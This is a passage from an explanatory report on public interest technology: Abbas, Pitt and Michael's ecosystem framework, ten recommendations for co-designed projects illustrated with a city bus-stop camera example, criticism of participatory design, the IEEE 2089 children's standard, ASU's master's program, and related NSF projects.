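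The roadmap's emphasis on people still fits the field in 2026. Beg (2026) argues in *The human firewall* that AI-driven risks combine technical, organizational and cognitive dimensions, and that AI can now be used to manipulate how people think. The roadmap had already extended security education to misinformation. But its hope that people will "instinctively" recognize a suspicious message looks weaker now that AI can write fluent, personal ones. A hospital would do better to teach staff to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, which works even when the message is convincing.

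The timetable is the most dated part of the plan. Five years of public engagement would run until 2028, while the tools and threats change within months. This makes the last recommendation, to keep analyzing new threats, more urgent than its position suggests, and an organization can act on it without waiting for the rest of the plan.

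## Designing technology with the public and teaching others to do it

Public engagement was the first phase of the security roadmap. Three of its authors had already published the ecosystem framework, a diagram for planning such work, in 2021. In 2024, they and two colleagues added ten recommendations for starting a project.

### The ecosystem framework

*Socio-Technical Design for Public Interest Technology* (Abbas, Pitt and Michael, 2021) begins with the problem of shared resources. When a community depends on a finite resource such as water, each member gains by taking more, and together they may use it up. The political economist Elinor Ostrom observed that many communities avoid this by agreeing on rules and following them. But the sociologist Robert Michels argued that a minority will inevitably learn to exploit the rules for its own benefit.

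The three authors see the same danger in digital systems. In a community energy scheme, households that already own electric cars might earn money by charging them during storms, while their neighbors have to choose between heating food and heating their homes. The authors want the people affected to take part in design. They complain that a leading theory of innovation focuses on the organizations that produce technology and offers little practical help with designing it around its users.

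The framework sets out what surrounds a public interest technology project. Abbas, Michael, Davlembayeva and colleagues (2024) describe its main elements in *Public Interest Technology for Innovation in Global Development*:

- a purpose, which must be to benefit citizens and communities
- stakeholders, with their experience and expertise, including groups that technology has usually neglected
- values, with justice and equity at the center
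- the law, regulation and public policy that apply in that setting
- the technology available for the task
- theories and design methods for turning values into a working system
- sources of finance

These elements affect one another, so a team cannot settle them one at a time. If a privacy law limits how long a city may keep video, some products become unsuitable. If the police pay for the cameras, they will probably expect to use the footage, and residents who distrust the police may stay away from the project's meetings. The framework can help a team notice a law it overlooked or a group it forgot to invite, but it provides no rule for choosing between values that conflict, such as privacy and safety.

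### Public interest as a requirement

Engineers usually separate functional requirements, which specify what a system does, from nonfunctional ones, which specify how well it does it. Abbas, Pitt and Michael add a "supra-functional" requirement for the public value the system should serve.

Suppose a city uses cameras and AI to count people waiting at bus stops, and sends extra buses where crowds form. The system meets its functional requirement, counting passengers, and its nonfunctional one, counting them with less than 5% error. In the city center, 8,000 riders now wait 9 minutes instead of 12. But the extra buses came from the outskirts, where 2,000 riders now wait 22 minutes instead of 20. The average wait has fallen from 13.6 minutes to 11.6, even though the riders who already waited longest now wait longer.

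The city could have prevented this with a supra-functional requirement that waits not increase in any district where they are already above average. It can check that requirement against its own records. A requirement that the system "be fair" would be useless, because no result would clearly violate it.

The paper's own example of such a requirement is democracy. It draws on value-sensitive design, a method of building technology around chosen human values, and a version of it called Democracy by Design. At the bus stops, this might mean letting riders see the rules for using the footage and vote to change them. Democracy is harder to measure than waiting time, so the city would have to specify which decisions riders control.

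### Ten recommendations for starting a project

The recommendations followed an online workshop held on September 12, 2023, alongside that year's IEEE symposium on technology and society. Abbas, Michael and Pitt wrote them with Dinara Davlembayeva of Cardiff University and Savvas Papagiannidis of Newcastle University. The five looked for common themes in the workshop's published papers, then added ideas from a journal special issue and their own earlier projects.

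They intend the recommendations for project leaders who are deciding whether a project is feasible and how to launch it. The ten fall into four stages:

1. Identify everyone with a direct or indirect stake, and work out who can realistically contribute. Choose ways of taking part that let these people define the problem together (recommendations 1 and 2).
2. Agree on what "public interest" and "public interest technology" mean in this setting. Start a discussion across disciplines about which values the project should put first (3 and 4).
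3. Pick the parts of the framework that matter to each group, add anything missing and adapt the diagram to the project. Then compare it with the concepts and tools that participants already use, to avoid reinventing them (5 to 8).
4. Agree on the intended outcome and on specific actions, and put the chosen parts of the framework into practice (9 and 10).

Abbas and colleagues (2024) state that they offer the recommendations as guidance and have not validated them. The workshop papers covered projects at different stages of development, and the researchers did not compare projects that followed the recommendations with projects that didn't. Six of the ten recommendations also refer to the ecosystem framework, so it would be difficult to test the recommendations without testing the framework too.

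### An example: cameras at bus stops

Before the city in the earlier example has bought anything, a vendor offers it software that counts waiting passengers and also flags "suspicious behavior" to the police.

In the first stage, the city has to decide whom to invite. A weekday meeting at city hall would attract the vendor, the police, shop owners and a few office commuters. It would probably miss night-shift cleaners, teenagers and people who sleep in bus shelters, although the cameras would record all of them. The city could instead hold short sessions at the stops, early and late in the day, and ask what is wrong with the service before mentioning cameras. Riders might say that full buses drive past people in wheelchairs, and counting riders would not solve that problem.

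The recommendations point to "design studios" as a method for sessions like these. Erica O'Neil and colleagues at ASU's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics developed the studios, in which participants work through questions, alternating between gathering ideas and narrowing them down. The studios focus on people whom a problem or system affects more than it affects others.

In the second stage, the participants may all support "the public interest" and mean different things by it. The transit agency wants shorter waits, the police want evidence of crime, and some riders want to travel without anyone tracking them. If nobody writes these differences down, the city can later claim support for a system that half the participants thought would only count passengers. A written agreement might accept anonymous counting, prohibit face recognition and list police access as unresolved.

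The word "suspicious" needs the same attention. In the journal special issue, Razvan Amironesei and Mark Díaz warn that AI data labelers' judgments depend on their culture and experience. A labeler in another country might mark a group of teenagers talking after dark as suspicious, and the software would then flag similar groups at every stop.

The third stage, in which participants compare the proposal with what they have, could save the city money. A driver may point out that fare cards already record where people board. Those records miss passengers who gave up waiting, but a few weeks of manual counts could fill the gap.

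The fourth stage is useless if the city has already signed the contract. Residents may spend three evenings discussing the cameras and then learn that they can decide only the wording of the warning sign. To avoid this, the council could promise in advance not to buy anything until it has published a reply to each proposal, with reasons for those it rejects. It should also include "no cameras" among the possible outcomes.

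### Criticism of participatory design

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, use the term "participation-washing" for involving the public to make a project look legitimate. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images help build AI, but only as workers. Residents who are consulted give an opinion and may never hear from the project again. Participation as justice takes much longer and requires the project to share power.

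The recommendations address part of this criticism well by bringing people in while the problem is still open, earlier than most consultations do. But they depend on agreement at several points and do not explain what to do if the participants cannot agree. They also do not mention paying people for their time, although Abbas, Pitt and Michael regard volunteers as "the true designers" of public interest technology. If the city relies on volunteers, it will hear mostly from people who can afford to attend.

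The 2021 editorial addresses the problem of power better than the recommendations do. It cites the political theorist Josiah Ober, who argued that a community should agree on basic rules against tyranny and make them hard to change. The bus project could adopt a few such rules at the start, including one that prevents the vendor or the police from unilaterally changing the agreed uses of the footage.

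Another criticism concerns who gets to define the public interest. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *towards defining public interest technology* (2024), Anne Washington and Joanne Cheung want technologists to clarify the term and adopt stronger principles on inclusion and disclosing conflicts of interest. The recommendations cover clarity and inclusion but not disclosure. In the bus project, everyone should know if a participating community group receives money from the camera company.

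Abbas and colleagues also report that many projects using information technology for economic development failed, partly because designers misunderstood local conditions, and that the field's harshest critics question whether development needs technology at all. The ninth recommendation is open to that objection because it asks the team what "design artifact" it wants, which assumes there will be one. But the recommendations are also meant to establish whether a project is feasible, so a team could still use them to decide against it.

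### A standard for children's digital services

IEEE 2089–2021, the voluntary standard on children's services, shows how public values can become design requirements. Many apps that children use were never designed for them, and company policies on suitable ages have been little more than suggestions. The standard is based on the 5Rights Principles, which come from a British children's rights charity.

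In the abstract that IEEE SSIT published in 2026, Michael lists harms that such safeguards could reduce, including apps that track a child's location by default, nudge children to spend money in a game or keep them scrolling automatically. She also wants companies to do child rights impact assessments, which examine how a product could affect the rights of the children who use it.

A development team could turn "respect children's privacy" into a requirement that a tester can check. The team first enters default location tracking in its register of risks to children. It then switches tracking off for every child's account and tests that an update does not switch it back on. If children later share their location because a game rewards them for it, the team adds the new hazard to the register and changes the reward.

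Michael seems mainly to have explained and promoted the standard. She co-wrote a 2021 article on age-appropriate digital services with Rys Farthing, Abbas and Genevieve Smith-Nunes, and she offers the standard as a lecture topic. Her IEEE biography does not credit her with writing or editing the standard.

The standard is also quicker for a company to use than the ecosystem framework, because other people have already chosen the values and the company has less to argue about. The company still needs to talk to children, who may use an app in ways that no adult on the team expected.

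### The master's degree

Michael also helped to turn these methods into a curriculum. In June 2020, ASU announced a Master of Science in Public Interest Technology, with online classes starting that August (ASU News, *ASU launches master of science in public interest technology*, 2020). She was its founding chair, according to her Museum of the Moving Image biography. The first teachers also included Robert Cook-Deegan, Erik Fisher and Mahmud Farooque (ASU News, *Creating technology leaders to serve the public*). Cook-Deegan had taken over as chair by July 2022.

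The degree was still accepting applications in October 2026, two years after Michael left ASU. It belongs to the School of Innovation Futures and requires 30 credits. Arizona State University's *Public Interest Technology, MS* lists four compulsory courses of three credits each:

- Principles of Public Interest Technology
- Co-designing the Future
- Technology Impact Assessments
- Public Engagement Strategies

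Electives make up 15 credits and an applied project the last three. The program encourages students to examine one problem from several angles across their courses and to finish with a plan they could carry out. A student interested in the bus stops could map the people affected in one course, assess the privacy risks in another and design the public sessions in a third.

Arizona State University's *Master of Science in Public Interest Technology (PIT) Graduate Student Handbook* (2022) says students should be able to use co-design "to innovate responsibly" and work in teams from different disciplines. They also learn to assess a project's technological, social, environmental and privacy effects. The handbook also calls for them to study both failed and successful systems.

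The university's degree page gives no enrollment, graduation or employment figures for this program. It lists possible careers, such as data privacy manager and policy analyst, and cites a high national ranking for employability, but that ranking covers the whole university. The degree is still offered, which suggests continuing demand. It is not known whether its graduates design technology differently, and a follow-up study of their applied projects would be a good way to find out.

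### The symposium and the public colloquia

The IEEE symposium that ASU hosted in November 2020 was on public interest technology. It drew about 200 papers and more than 400 authors from 27 countries, according to ASU News' *Developing public interest technology for the future* (2020). The program ran about 16 hours a day for four days to suit different time zones. On the second day, it joined with the annual meeting of the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of American universities that includes ASU.

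A series of online colloquia led up to the symposium, and the organizers used the format to teach. For one 90-minute session, on locating people through their internet addresses and recognizing them by their faces, IEEE SSIT's *Public Interest Technology Colloquium Series* gives each speaker a different task. James Winterbottom, who had written a book on internet location, represented industry. Eusebio Scornavacca covered the business side, and Michael covered the technology. Farah Najar Arevalo then identified problems, Martin Perez Comisso suggested ways forward, and Salah Hamdoun moderated.

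This is a sensible way to make specialists address the same question in turn. But none of the listed roles was for someone the technology had harmed, such as a person misidentified by a face recognition system. The public could register for the session, but that is closer to public education than to co-design.

### Two National Science Foundation projects

The US National Science Foundation supported two ASU projects that connect to this work. Michael did not lead either of them.

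Award 1828010, "Citizen-Centered Smart Cities and Smart Living", provided just under $3 million for graduate training from September 2018 to August 2023. InformalScience's *NRT* describes a plan to train 38 master's and doctoral students, fund 24 of them, and involve more than 300 others in some activities. Students would take courses across disciplines, work as interns and do research on subjects such as transportation, safety and public engagement. They could test ideas at sites including ASU's football stadium, which the university had fitted with smart technology, as ASU News reported in *$3M grant supports education and training on smart cities* (2018).

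Sethuraman Panchanathan first led the project, and Michael Kennedy later replaced him. Katina Michael is not a listed investigator, but the award supported her 2023 editorial on the paradox, *AI in Cybersecurity*. Her exact role in the training is unclear.

In its fourth year, the traineeship took five students from ASU's Thunderbird School of Global Management, according to Das Tor News' *National Science Foundation Research Traineeship Welcomes Thunderbird School of Global Management*. These accounts describe plans and recruitment but don't cover whether the trainees learned to involve citizens better or changed any city's decisions.

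Michael had a clearer role in the robot project, which began in 2019 with a $1 million grant. Siddharth Srivastava, a computer scientist at ASU, led a team of ten that included specialists in robot control, tutoring systems and law. They wanted factory workers to be able to give an adaptive robot new tasks without needing a computer science degree. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Siddharth Srivastava Awarded NSF Grant on AI and the Future of Work* (2019) explains that this is difficult because such a robot's behavior may change from day to day, so a fixed training course would soon be out of date.

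The team's solution was to build the teaching into the robot. In an example from ASU Now's *What happens when technology advancements threaten to automate people's jobs?* (2019), a worker asks why the robot's arm did not take the direct route. The robot answers that its hand might have hit a table. The worker now knows one of the robot's limits and can move the table or change the task. If a software update changes how the robot plans its movements, the worker can ask again.

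Michael studied the project's economic and social effects, including whether workers received adequate training. She doubted that replacing people with robots would always save money, because robots also need power, updates and maintenance. She also warned that companies tend to spend less on training when they spend more on machines, which raises the risk of accidents.

The 2019 announcements describe the design but give no results from a factory. A fair trial would compare workers who learn from the robot with workers taught by an ordinary instructor, then change the robot's behavior and measure how many mistakes each group makes. The announcements mention no factory workers on the team. By the standard of Michael's later work on co-design, those workers should have helped decide what the robot would teach and which parts of their jobs it should leave alone.
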